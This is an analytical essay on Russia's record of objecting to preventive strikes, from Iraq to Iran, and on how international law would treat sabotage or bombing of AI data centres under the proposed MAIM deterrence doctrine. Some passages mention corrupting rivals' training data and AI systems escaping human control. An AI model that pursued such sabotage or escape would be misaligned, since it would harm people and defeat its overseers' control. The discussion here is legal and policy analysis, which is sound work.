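In early 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom were preparing to invade Iraq, which they accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned there the previous November under Security Council Resolution 1441. Putin set out Russia's position on 9 February, in an interview published by Scoop as *Putin Interview with France-3 Television* (2003). He said the only task was to make sure Iraq had no such weapons, or to find them and have Iraq destroy them. He added that the inspectors had found nothing so far and that only the Security Council could decide to use force.

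Putin also said that nothing in the Charter allowed the Council to change a country's government, "whether we like the regime or not". Russia did not need such a strict limit to oppose an invasion, because the Council had not voted for one. He was more flexible about disarmament. He said Russia would work with the other members of the Council if the situation called for a tougher position, but that the inspectors' results had given no grounds for one.

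Igor Ivanov, the foreign minister, addressed the Council on 19 March, hours before the war began. (Sergei Ivanov, whose list of triggers alarmed NATO that October, was the defence minister.) According to the United Nations' *Importance of Humanitarian Aid for Iraq Stressed*, Igor Ivanov said that Iraq had met virtually all the inspectors' conditions and that they could finish disarming it peacefully. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, was less positive at the same meeting. He regretted that three and a half months of work had not brought the necessary assurances that Iraq had no banned weapons. But he was also sorry that there was no more time for inspections, which supports Igor Ivanov's main point that inspections, the alternative to war, were unfinished.

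PBS News Hour's *France, Germany, Russia Decry U.S. Attack Plans* (2003) quotes Ivanov as saying that if there were "indisputable facts" showing a "direct threat to the United States" from Iraq, Russia would be ready to use every means the Charter provided to remove it. He said the Council had no such facts.

Ivanov's statement is one of the few in which a Russian minister objecting to another state's first strike described what would have justified one. He did not require an armed attack or say how imminent the danger had to be, but he limited the response to what the UN Charter allows, which could mean a Security Council decision or self-defence. His condition therefore permits collective action against a distant threat and leaves open whether a state may act alone against an imminent one. It sets a high standard of proof in either case, and Russia's case for invading Ukraine in 2022 fell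 far short of it.

The next day Putin declared that nothing could justify the invasion. Russia sent his statement to the IAEA, which published it as *Communication of 21 March 2003 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2003). In it, Putin said that Iraq had posed no threat to its neighbours or anyone else, that it was weak after a ten-year blockade, and that the presence of inspectors made it even less dangerous. He also said that he had no information that Iraq supported international terrorism, and that only a country's own citizens should decide on its government. He warned that no country would feel secure if "the law of the fist" replaced international law.

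Putin claimed that Iraq posed no threat, although to refute a plea of anticipatory self-defence he needed to show only that no attack was imminent. By denying any threat, he avoided saying whether a state could lawfully strike a dangerous enemy that was not yet about to attack. He might have had trouble answering that question, because Russia had threatened to strike fighters in Georgia six months earlier.

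The United Nations' *Security Council Concludes Two-Day Debate on Military Action in Iraq* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom called the war necessary to disarm Iraq and said existing resolutions authorised it. They did not mainly argue that Iraq was about to attack. Russia replied that Resolution 1441 did not authorise force, and most speakers agreed that the war was unlawful. UN News' *Security Council ends Iraq debate, hears overwhelming appeal for aid to civilians* quotes Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, describing the military action as unprovoked and a violation of international law.

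Putin also worried that the war could destabilise Russia's neighbours, as he tells officials from the Commonwealth of Independent States in Dawn's *Putin fears spillover in ex-Soviet states*. By October his defence minister was treating instability in those countries as a possible reason for Russia to use force, and Putin, who had warned that the American example would spread, had reserved the right to strike first if others kept doing so.

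Putin did not change his view of the Iraq war itself. In December he told a soldier during a televised question session that there had been no international terrorists in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. In the same answer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Putin Uses Televised Q&A to Kick Off His Reelection Bid*, he said that empires had always suffered from a feeling of invulnerability and of "always being in the right", and that he hoped this would not happen to Russia's American partners.

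### Syria from 2014

In September 2014 the United States and several allies began bombing the Islamic State, an armed group that had captured large parts of Iraq and Syria. The United States told the United Nations that it was defending Iraq, which had asked for help, against attacks from Syrian territory that the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to prevent. Russia's foreign ministry had already said that bombing Syria without its government's consent or a Security Council decision would be aggression. When Russia began its own air campaign in Syria a year later, it cited the Syrian government's request as its legal basis.

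Russia objected to the American strikes on the Islamic State in Syria on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that even a state fighting a real enemy needed Syria's consent to bomb it on Syrian soil. Russia did not need to dispute imminence, because the Islamic State was already attacking Iraq. But in September 2002 Russia had sent the United Nations a letter about the Chechen fighters in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. In it, Russia had itself used the words "unable or unwilling" about territories outside government control, and had reserved the right to act in Georgia without the Georgian government's consent.

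Russia's 2002 argument about Georgia covers governments that are unable to act against terrorists as well as those that are unwilling. A Russian lawyer could try to distinguish Syria because its government was at least not unwilling. It was fighting the Islamic State and had offered to cooperate with other countries against it. But it had lost control of Raqqa and much of eastern Syria, so judged by inability, the case for striking without consent was stronger in Syria than in Georgia. If Russia thinks consent is always necessary, it has to give up the argument it made in 2002.

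In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France responded to a suspected chemical attack in the town of Douma with missile strikes on sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Putin called the strikes aggression and objected that the three governments had not waited for international inspectors to investigate, much as Russia had argued over Iraq. Only China and Bolivia joined Russia in voting for its draft resolution condemning the strikes. Britain justified them as humanitarian intervention, a doctrine that Russia's international lawyers came close to invoking in March 2022 to defend the invasion of Ukraine.

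### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June. Russia's foreign ministry condemned the American attack the same day. In the version the Belfer Center quotes, it said that striking a sovereign state's territory, "no matter what arguments are used to justify it", grossly violated international law, the UN Charter and earlier Security Council resolutions on "such actions". The resolution on Osirak is the closest match. Meduza's *Russia condemns U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* (2025) reports that the ministry found it especially alarming that a permanent member of the Council had carried out the strikes.

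The Osirak resolution is a strong precedent because the Security Council condemned a raid on a nuclear site under inspection, and the United States voted in favor. In 1981, however, the IAEA testified that Iraq was meeting its obligations, whereas on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the agency's governing board declared that Iran was not. Russia voted against that finding, but it could no longer simply cite the inspectors, as it had over Osirak and Iraq. The phrase about arguments not mattering meant it did not have to discuss Iran's record.

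Taken literally, the phrase is too broad. The justification does matter, because a state that has suffered an armed attack may lawfully strike the attacker's territory. The ministry presumably meant that none of the American arguments was good enough, but it did not say why. If the ministry meant the sentence as a general rule, Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have broken that rule, whatever Putin had said about NATO or the Donbas. Like the United States, Russia was a permanent member of the Security Council when it invaded.

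In a Völkerrechtsblog post, Khachatryan makes a more careful legal case against the strikes. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and nobody had credibly shown that it was preparing a direct attack, so Israel could rely only on the looser test of imminence. Khachatryan found no public evidence that Iran's leaders had decided on a nuclear attack or that June 2025 was the last chance to stop one. The United States said it was preventing an imminent threat and supporting Israel's self-defence, but it had to judge independently whether Israel had a right to defend itself.

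A commenter on the article argued that Israel's plea of self-defence was "by no means out of thin air", because Iran had repeatedly threatened to eliminate Israel and had armed Hamas and Hezbollah, which had attacked it. A reply on the same page conceded that Iran's high levels of uranium enrichment were hard to explain by civilian needs, but argued that a threat of force has to be specific and credible, that supplying weapons does not always amount to an armed attack, and that the strikes on Iran were too remote from Hamas's attacks to count as defence against them. The reply is persuasive on the public evidence. The case would have been harder if Israel had shown that Iran was directing ongoing attacks, because Israel's claim would not then have depended on predicting a nuclear strike.

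Khachatryan also compares the strikes with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He stresses that they differ greatly in scale and context, but considers both to be preventive uses of force presented as self-defence. A critic who applies the same rule to both can agree with Russia's objections to the strikes on Iran without accepting its justification for invading Ukraine.

### Iran, February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2026) called this a "deliberate, premeditated, and unprovoked act of armed aggression". It repeated the 2003 arguments about sovereignty and regime change. It said the attackers were openly trying to remove the leaders of a state that had refused to submit to them, and were using the fear of an Iranian bomb as cover.

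The ministry put more weight on nuclear dangers than Russia had over Iraq. It warned of a possible "radiological disaster" and said that bombing nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards was unacceptable. This argument is useful to Russia because it rests on the sites' status and would protect them whatever inspectors had found there, even if their owner was suspected of breaking the rules. The ministry also predicted that the strikes would push other countries towards "ever more grave means" of protecting themselves, probably meaning nuclear weapons. Troyanovsky had likewise said in 1981 that Israel's raid made it harder to stop the spread of such weapons.

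Some of the ministry's other complaints could also apply to Russia's behaviour in early 2022. The ministry treated the build-up of American forces in the region as proof that the attack was premeditated. It also objected that the strikes came under cover of negotiations and after Israel had assured Russia that it did not want a military confrontation with Iran. Before invading Ukraine, Russia had massed its army on the border, denied for weeks that it would attack, and taken part in talks on its security demands.

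Moscow could answer that it had a right of self-defence in 2022 and the attackers of Iran did not. Russia had filed a notice under Article 51 and claimed that Donetsk and Luhansk had asked for help. But the ministry's statement on Iran did not mention Article 51 or explain what evidence of an Iranian attack would have been enough. It called the strikes "unprovoked", which implies that there had been no armed attack but does not address a claim that one was imminent. The omission matters because Putin's own argument in 2022 cited what he described as a growing threat from NATO, not an imminent attack. A Russian official who explained in detail why a future Iranian bomb could not justify force would have trouble defending that argument.

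Other governments were divided. According to Fortune (2026), European and Middle Eastern countries worded their statements carefully to avoid either endorsing unilateral American action or directly condemning the United States. China said it was "highly concerned". New Zealand's prime minister and foreign minister said that a government's legitimacy rests on the support of its people, and that Iran's rulers had lost that support long ago. Two days before the invasion of Ukraine, Sergey Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, had similarly said that Ukraine's government did not represent the whole population. Neither claim creates a right to use force, because the Charter protects states whether or not their governments are popular.

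Russia had its own interests in Iran, which WTOP's *Russian Foreign Ministry condemns US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026) describes as a major trading partner and a buyer of Russian weapons. Russia called an emergency meeting of the Security Council on the day of the strikes. But SCEEUS (2026), a Swedish research centre on Eastern Europe, found that Russia gave Iran no material military support, although there were allegations that it had shared intelligence. If Russia accepted that Iran was the victim of an armed attack, it could lawfully have helped defend Iran at Iran's request. Declining to do so was a policy choice and does not weaken Russia's legal objection.

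The table lists each of Russia's main objections beside the Russian act or claim that is hardest to reconcile with it. The last row includes Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine in March 2022, when fighting caused a fire at the site. Ukraine had placed the station under IAEA safeguards.

| Case | Russian argument | Russian act or claim that sits worst with it |
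|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Sovereignty and the inspectors' findings; preventive war is aggression | Putin's use of Ukraine's alleged nuclear ambitions to justify the 2022 invasion |
| Iraq, 2003: the decision to use force | Only the Security Council can authorise it; Iraq posed no threat | Putin's statement that October that Russia might strike first if others kept doing so |
| Iraq, 2003: regime change | Only a country's citizens may choose its government | The 2022 aim to "denazify" Ukraine |
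| Syria, from 2014 | Force requires the consent of Damascus or a Council decision | The 2002 letter on Pankisi, with its words "unable or unwilling" |
| Iran, June 2025 | The Charter and earlier resolutions forbid such strikes, whatever the justification | The invasion of Ukraine by a permanent member of the Council |
| Iran, February 2026 | Sovereignty, no provocation, and danger to safeguarded nuclear sites | The 2022 invasion during talks, and the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia power station |

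## What a preventive strike on an AI programme would be in law

Israel bombed Osirak because it feared a weapon that Iraq had not yet built. In March 2025 three American writers predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would come to treat advanced AI in a similar way, and that any state's bid for AI dominance would meet "preventive sabotage by rivals" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems.

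### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, argues that a state with sole control of such a system could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals who saw this coming would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

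Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM rivals act while the AI system is still under development. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Force used in this way would be preventive, unless the targeted state was also about to attack.

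Governments would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply chain for AI chips, and suggests that such a regime may emerge without anyone agreeing to it.

The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this could let one country get far ahead of the rest or produce a system that nobody controls.

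### Objections to the proposal

A government cannot respond to a recursion that it does not know about. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, fear that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja, who summarise the RAND critique, reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that talks and inspections would reduce them. Their point about inspections is fair, but until governments agree on inspections, a doctrine that makes sabotage normal gives a badly informed government one more reason to attempt it.

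Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if necessary. Acting on earlier signs would leave more time, but the evidence of danger, which matters for any claim of self-defence, would be weaker.

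Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a government that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The reply is that threats would still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which it calls a "dangerously unstable situation". MAIM therefore discourages states from hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This is difficult for a government that also wants to keep criminals and spies away from its most valuable technology.

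The RAND researchers' remaining objection, which is closer to law, is that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", and that a bid for total dominance through AI could itself count as an act of war. International law applies different rules to different kinds of sabotage, such as spying on a laboratory and bombing it.

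### From espionage to missiles

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, covers milder steps and is based on a chapter they published in 2024. They asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI by cyber means. They found no rule of international law that forbids espionage or cyber sabotage as such, so whether an operation is lawful depends on how the state carries it out and what effects it has.

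Corn and Jensen think corrupting training data is unlikely to be a use of force but may be unlawful intervention. An intervention is unlawful if it is coercive and concerns a matter that international law leaves each state free to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen think the intended outcome matters most. Quietly making a rival's model less accurate might break no rule, but sabotage meant to dictate the rival's decisions might be unlawful.

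MAIM fits the second description better. A state can deter its rival only if the rival knows that more sabotage will follow unless it changes course. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) collects fifteen governments' views on law in cyberspace. In it, Singapore gives cyberattacks on infrastructure as an example of intervention when they aim to make its government "take or forbear a certain course of action" on a sovereign matter. A campaign to make a government abandon its AI programme would come close to this example. If the programme belonged to a private company, the attacker could argue that it had coerced only the company, but that argument would be weak if the aim was to change national policy.

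Cyber operations can also be a use of force. Australia's entry compares their scale and effects, including deaths, injuries and serious damage to objects or to the functioning of infrastructure, with those of conventional operations. Malware that destroyed a hall full of AI chips would probably qualify. It would also be an armed attack only if it did as much harm as a conventional armed attack. Singapore goes further, saying that a long outage of critical infrastructure might in some circumstances be an armed attack even if it causes no deaths or physical damage. An attack on a data centre could cause such an outage if hospitals or banks depended on the same building.

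Stuxnet, the best-known case, shows how reluctant governments are to apply these tests. The malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider it a use of force but that no state had formally said so. The PIR Center (2022), a Moscow security think tank, asked how the UN could have classified the operation if Iran had obtained proof of who was responsible. It reported that leading experts and diplomats from Russia and NATO countries could not answer.

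Bombing a data centre is a use of force against the state where the building stands, whoever owns the building. A strike that destroyed a major facility or killed its staff would almost certainly be an armed attack. Bombing a chip factory in a third country would also be a use of force, and that country might have no part in the dispute. Restricting chip exports is not a use of force.

| Step | Likely classification | What the victim may do |
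|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model or spying on a laboratory | Not intervention or force as such | Protest, expel diplomats, impose lawful sanctions |
| Corrupting training data | Intervention if coercive; force unlikely | Countermeasures without force, if the act was unlawful |
| Destroying chips or cooling equipment with malware | Probably force; an armed attack if the harm is grave enough | Self-defence only if it was an armed attack |
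| Bombing or firing missiles at a data centre | Force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defence, if necessary and proportionate |

A state that carried out the last two steps would need a legal justification. It could not justify them as countermeasures, because countermeasures may not involve force. Corn and Jensen also conclude that in most cases developing AI is not an unlawful intervention that could justify countermeasures. Without the other state's consent or a Security Council decision, the attacker would have to rely on self-defence.

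A threat to bomb any data centre running a recursion could itself breach Article 2(4) if the bombing would be unlawful. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage, so that rivals know what to avoid. Such signals would be much more specific than Putin's 2003 warning, which would make them easier to recognise as unlawful threats.

### Whether an unfinished system can be an imminent attack

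In 2024, Corn and Jensen called it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI in general, not superintelligence. More powerful systems make the question more serious, but self-defence still depends on an expected attack, not a rival's capabilities.

A missile that is fuelled, aimed and under orders to launch only has to be fired to do harm. In an AI training run, developers pass large quantities of data through a model on thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal values to improve its performance. People can use the resulting system for medicine, software or weapons, or it may have no particular use. Someone would usually still have to adapt it, choose a target and give an order before it could be used in an attack.

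Outsiders would also find it hard to tell what a data centre is doing, because it looks much the same from above whether it is training a military system or running an online shop. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon uses both Google's general public cloud and separate secure networks, which makes it hard to know whether a given server holds "a student’s homework or Air Force R&D".

Supporters of MAIM could rely on the last-chance test of imminence. Australia's entry in the United Nations compendium quotes a version by George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general. He said a state may act when an attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

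A recursion could meet the requirement about the last opportunity if it really gave one state the power to disable its rivals' defences. It would not meet the requirement about commitment, because building a system, even one meant to secure dominance, does not show a decision to attack anyone with it. Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer this by arguing that states cannot trust one another. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. That may well be true, but Putin also distrusted NATO in 2022, and his distrust was not evidence that NATO was about to attack.

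They also argue that a rival which hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". This is weak legal evidence, because governments protect valuable technology for many reasons, including fear of the sabotage proposed under MAIM. An intercepted order to use the new system against another country's nuclear forces as soon as it worked would be far better evidence. If the state carrying out the preventive strike also showed that it would have no later chance to prevent that use, the last-chance test might be met before training finished.

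The clearest lawful case involves a system already in use. Suppose AI agents running in a data centre have broken into another country's power grid and are hours from shutting it down, which would kill hospital patients. Australia and Singapore accept self-defence against an imminent cyber operation that would amount to an armed attack. The data centre would have much the same role as a missile launcher. Bombing it would still be unlawful if the victim could stop the attack by disconnecting the grid or disabling the agents remotely.

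Loss of control is harder to fit into these rules. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state began a recursion, because it might produce a system that no government controlled. In that case there would be no enemy decision to prove. The nearest legal argument is "unable or unwilling", applied to a government that could not stop the system, but that doctrine still requires an attack that has begun or is about to begin. The risk that a future system might escape does not meet that requirement.

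In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose relaxing the law further to allow a state to act against a "non-imminent and latent threat" of a grave use of force. They admit that this is controversial, and their argument concerns AI built into physical machines, not programmes to develop AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that norms will "adapt to strategic realities" and that states will then find sabotage easy to justify. They concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They may be right about the future, but their prediction does not make a strike lawful now.

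The Security Council could authorise force against a distant threat from AI, but in practice it could not do so against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because both have a veto. Consent is a more promising legal basis. States could sign a treaty that let inspectors check data centres and shut down forbidden training runs. The more cooperative versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement of this kind.

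### The strikes on data centres in 2026

Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. Lawyers soon responded, mainly by asking what a party to a war may target. An analysis on the website Just Security found that Iran's bombardment had started an armed conflict with both countries, but expressly did not address whether Iran had any right to use force there. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concluded that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes.

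The law they applied, international humanitarian law, binds both sides regardless of who started the war. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre with civilian and military users may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A large AI laboratory working for an army might meet this test during a war, but its military value would not entitle anyone to bomb it in peacetime.

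According to *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality*, legal scholars have mainly studied how armies use AI once they are fighting, and have paid much less attention to its role in decisions to start fighting. Corn and Jensen offer one of the few legal analyses of sabotage against a rival's AI programme, but they concentrate on data and cyber operations, not bombing.

### Russia's position on cyber operations and self-defence

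Russia could call a missile strike on one of its data centres an armed attack without any new legal theory. Calling cyber sabotage an armed attack would be harder, because Russian officials have spent years resisting attempts to spell out how self-defence applies in what they call "information space".

In 2011 Russia's Defence Ministry issued the government's *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces*, which lists individual and collective self-defence among the principles that guide Russian forces in information space. If a conflict there escalates into a crisis, the forces may exercise the right of self-defence by any means compatible with international law. The paper defines a crisis as a stage at which military force is in use, so it does not claim a right to strike before an attack. It also uses the term "information weapons" freely.

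Russian diplomats took a different position at the UN. In 2017 a group of experts from 25 governments failed to agree on a report about cyber security. *Back to Square One?*, from NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes how Russia, China and Cuba opposed language on self-defence and countermeasures, which critics feared would legitimise war in cyberspace. Andrei Krutskikh, Putin's envoy on the subject, said reliable ways of identifying attackers had to come first. Yet he also called for an "equation mark between cyber attacks and armed attacks in other domains", which would have made self-defence easier to claim.

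The Russian Federation (2020) later told another UN working group that information and communications technologies "do not fit the definition of a weapon" and that they were used in a near "legal vacuum". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper. It also matters less than it seems to, because the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons a state uses.

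In *Statement by Vassily Nebenzia* (August 2020), Nebenzia attacked the "notorious concept of 'preventive military cyber strikes'", which he said relied on a flawed reading of an "alleged right" to self-defence in cyberspace. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at an open VTC* (June 2021), he complained that technologically advanced states were promoting such strikes even against critical infrastructure. The early cyber steps of MAIM come close to what he described.

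Russia's most formal statement is its entry in the United Nations compendium. In it, Russia accepts that the Charter's main principles apply to information space, including the ban on force and the rule against interference in other states' affairs. It also says that applying the law there "should not be automatic" and calls for a binding treaty. Russia mentions neither self-defence nor Article 51, while Australia and Singapore both explicitly claim the right to self-defence. Because Article 51 is part of the Charter, the omission does not amount to a denial of that right, but it leaves Russia without a published test for when a cyber operation becomes an armed attack.

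Russia's position has changed little since. In its *Statement by the Russian Delegation at the Seventh Session* (2024), the Russian Mission to the UN again rejected the "automatic and full application" of existing law and asked for a treaty. Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, writes in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* (2026) that there are still no settled criteria for calling a cyber operation an attack or a use of force. *There and Back Again?*, an article on Russia's efforts to regulate cyber warfare, says that the country's use of cyber operations against Ukraine makes its calls for rules "sound hollow".

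If foreign malware destroyed a Russian data centre and killed its staff, Moscow could still claim self-defence by comparing the damage with that of a bomb. Australia and Singapore use this method, but Russia has insisted for years that nobody should simply transfer existing law to cyberspace. Russia would also have to meet its own standard of proof. Its entry in the compendium says that no state should publicly blame another for an incident without the necessary technical evidence, and covert sabotage is designed to leave as little evidence as possible. For lesser damage, Russia could more easily rely on the rule against interference, which it already accepts, but that rule gives no right to respond with force.

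Russian officials speak more freely outside the UN. On 2 March 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, said that disabling any country's satellites was a "casus belli", or reason to go to war. In the same remarks, reported in Interfax's *Cyberattacks on Russian satellites are casus belli* (2022), he promised to send evidence to the security service and prosecutors so that they could open criminal cases, which is how a government responds to a crime rather than an armed attack. A brief Russian-language search found no comment by a Russian official or scholar on MAIM, so Rogozin's remarks on satellites and Nebenzia's on critical infrastructure are the nearest available guides to how Moscow might describe an attack on AI data centres.

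## Whether Russia could object to such a strike

If foreign missiles or malware wrecked an AI data centre, Russia could protest at the United Nations, and its critics would reply that it had invaded Ukraine. They might mean that Russia had lost the legal right to complain, that no single principle could justify both the complaint and the invasion, or that nobody would believe a Russian ambassador who appealed to the UN Charter. These charges need separate answers because a state can contradict itself without losing its legal rights, and others may not believe it even when it is consistent.

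### Whether a lawbreaker may invoke the law

*Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", is the argument that the accuser has done the same thing. International courts have rarely accepted it as a defence. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of aggression against Poland, although one of its judges came from the Soviet Union, which had invaded Poland in the same month as Germany. A similar argument did help Admiral Karl Dönitz at sentencing. His lawyer showed that the US Navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific, much as Germany had in the Atlantic. The judges still found that Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but they did not add to his sentence for it. In 2000 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected *tu quoque* in its *Kupreškić* judgment, holding that humanitarian duties do not depend on whether the enemy observes them.

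The narrower clean hands doctrine stops a state from complaining of a wrong connected to its own earlier misconduct (Toh 2024, *Did the ICJ Wash its Hands out of the Controversies*). Lawyers often trace it to a 1937 dispute over the River Meuse. The Netherlands objected to a Belgian lock that drew water from the river, although it operated a similar one. The predecessor of the International Court of Justice rejected the complaint. Judge Manley Hudson added that a state that keeps breaking a mutual obligation should not be allowed to take advantage of a similar breach by the other side.

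Hudson's version is the most awkward for Russia because Russia and the United States owe each other the same duty not to use force, and Russia's occupation of Ukrainian land is a continuing breach of it. But Hudson was discussing a treaty between two neighbours about a river. The ban on force protects every state, so if the United States bombed China, Russia's misconduct could not deprive China of that protection.

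Russia has itself pleaded clean hands at least twice, and the argument failed both times. In the case brought by former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, the arbitrators refused to treat the doctrine as a general principle that bars claims. When Ukraine sued in 2017 under treaties on terrorist financing and racial discrimination, Russia argued that Ukraine described attacks in the Donbas as terrorism while using heavy weapons against civilians there. In its judgment of 31 January 2024, the International Court of Justice said that it had never accepted the doctrine as custom or as a general principle, and that clean hands could not be a defence on the merits once the Court had jurisdiction and the claim was admissible. The Court found Russia in breach of both treaties, although *Comments on the ICJ Judgment on Application of the International Convention* (Kowalczewska and Pauli, 2024)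 counts only four successful charges out of nineteen.

Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, the judge Russia appointed for the case, disagreed. He thought the conditions for applying the doctrine were met, according to the headings of his opinion published by the ICJ. If his colleagues had agreed, other states could now quote the judgment against Russia.

Toh points out that the Court gave almost no reasons for its ruling, and that in a 2023 case between Iran and the United States it had merely reserved its position. A government might therefore raise the doctrine again, perhaps at an earlier stage of a case. Toh still thinks the Court is unlikely to adopt it soon, partly because it would let one state escape scrutiny just because another had committed a similar wrong. That is a good reason to reject the doctrine for the ban on force in particular, because many powerful states have broken the ban at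 some time, and few of them could object to new breaches if their own barred them from doing so.

Estoppel prevents a state from abandoning a clear position after another state has relied on that position to its detriment. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the International Court of Justice held Thailand to a map that it had accepted for decades, although the map placed a disputed temple in Cambodia. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the Court refused to bind West Germany to a rule in a treaty it had not ratified, because West Germany had not clearly and consistently accepted the rule and neither Denmark nor the Netherlands had suffered by relying on its conduct.

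Russia's statements on preemptive force would fail the same test because they contradict one another and so do not state a clear position. The United States would also have to show that it had relied on Putin's view of the law when it bombed a data centre, and that claim would not be credible.

None of these doctrines takes away Russia's right to object. Russia could object even if China were the victim, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility let any state demand an end to a breach of a duty owed to the whole international community. The ban on aggression is a standard example of such a duty.

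Russia's invasion of Ukraine limits the strikes it could validly object to, because Ukraine may defend itself and ask others to help for as long as the attack continues. If Ukraine asked the United States to destroy a Russian data centre that was guiding missiles towards Ukrainian cities, a necessary and proportionate strike would be lawful collective self-defence. Russia could still object, but its objection would have no legal merit, and it could not claim self-defence if it struck back. This argument does not cover a strike on a laboratory that the United States fears only because of what it might build in a few years.

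Probably no court would hear Russia's complaint. Mälksoo (2024), in *Application of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing*, describes Russia's long reluctance to let judges decide political disputes. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the Russian government wanted to limit arbitration to questions about treaties "of no political significance". Russia would probably object in the Security Council, where it has a vote and a veto regardless of its record.

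### Four Russian positions as general rules

Whether Russia would contradict itself is a question about principles. A government that claims a right under law must accept that other states in the same situation have it too. Russia's main positions since 2002 can therefore be tested by writing each as a rule that any state could use:

- Raids rule (Georgia, 2002): a state may strike bases abroad from which armed groups raid its territory if the government there cannot or will not stop them.
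- Reciprocity rule (Putin, 2003): a state may strike first if other states keep doing so.
- Survival rule (Putin on NATO, 2022): a state may strike a growing threat to its existence before an attack is close.
- Charter rule (Osirak, Iraq and Iran): a state may use force only after an armed attack or with a Security Council mandate.

No Russian official has stated the positions in exactly these terms, and Putin and his ministers might reject some of the wording. The Charter rule is also stricter than the condition Igor Ivanov described in 2003.

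The table applies the same rules to three hypothetical attacks and, in its last column, to the invasion of Ukraine. In the first attack, American missiles destroy a data centre in China. In the second, American malware ruins thousands of chips in a Russian data centre. In the third, Russian missiles destroy a data centre in a NATO country. Each data centre is training a powerful AI system that nobody has yet used to attack anyone. In each case, the host government has not consented to the attack and the Security Council has not authorised it.

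| Does the rule permit it? | US bombs a Chinese data centre | US malware wrecks a Russian one | Russia bombs a Western one | Russia invades Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raids rule | No | No | No | No |
| Reciprocity rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survival rule | Yes, if the threat is grave enough | Yes, if the threat is grave enough | Yes, if the threat is grave enough | Yes, on Putin's account |
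| Charter rule | No | No, if the damage amounts to force | No | No, unless Donetsk and Luhansk were states under attack |

To condemn both American attacks and still defend its invasion of Ukraine, Moscow needs a rule that prohibits the attacks but permits the invasion. The UN Charter rule comes closest, but only if Russia's claims about Donetsk and Luhansk are correct.

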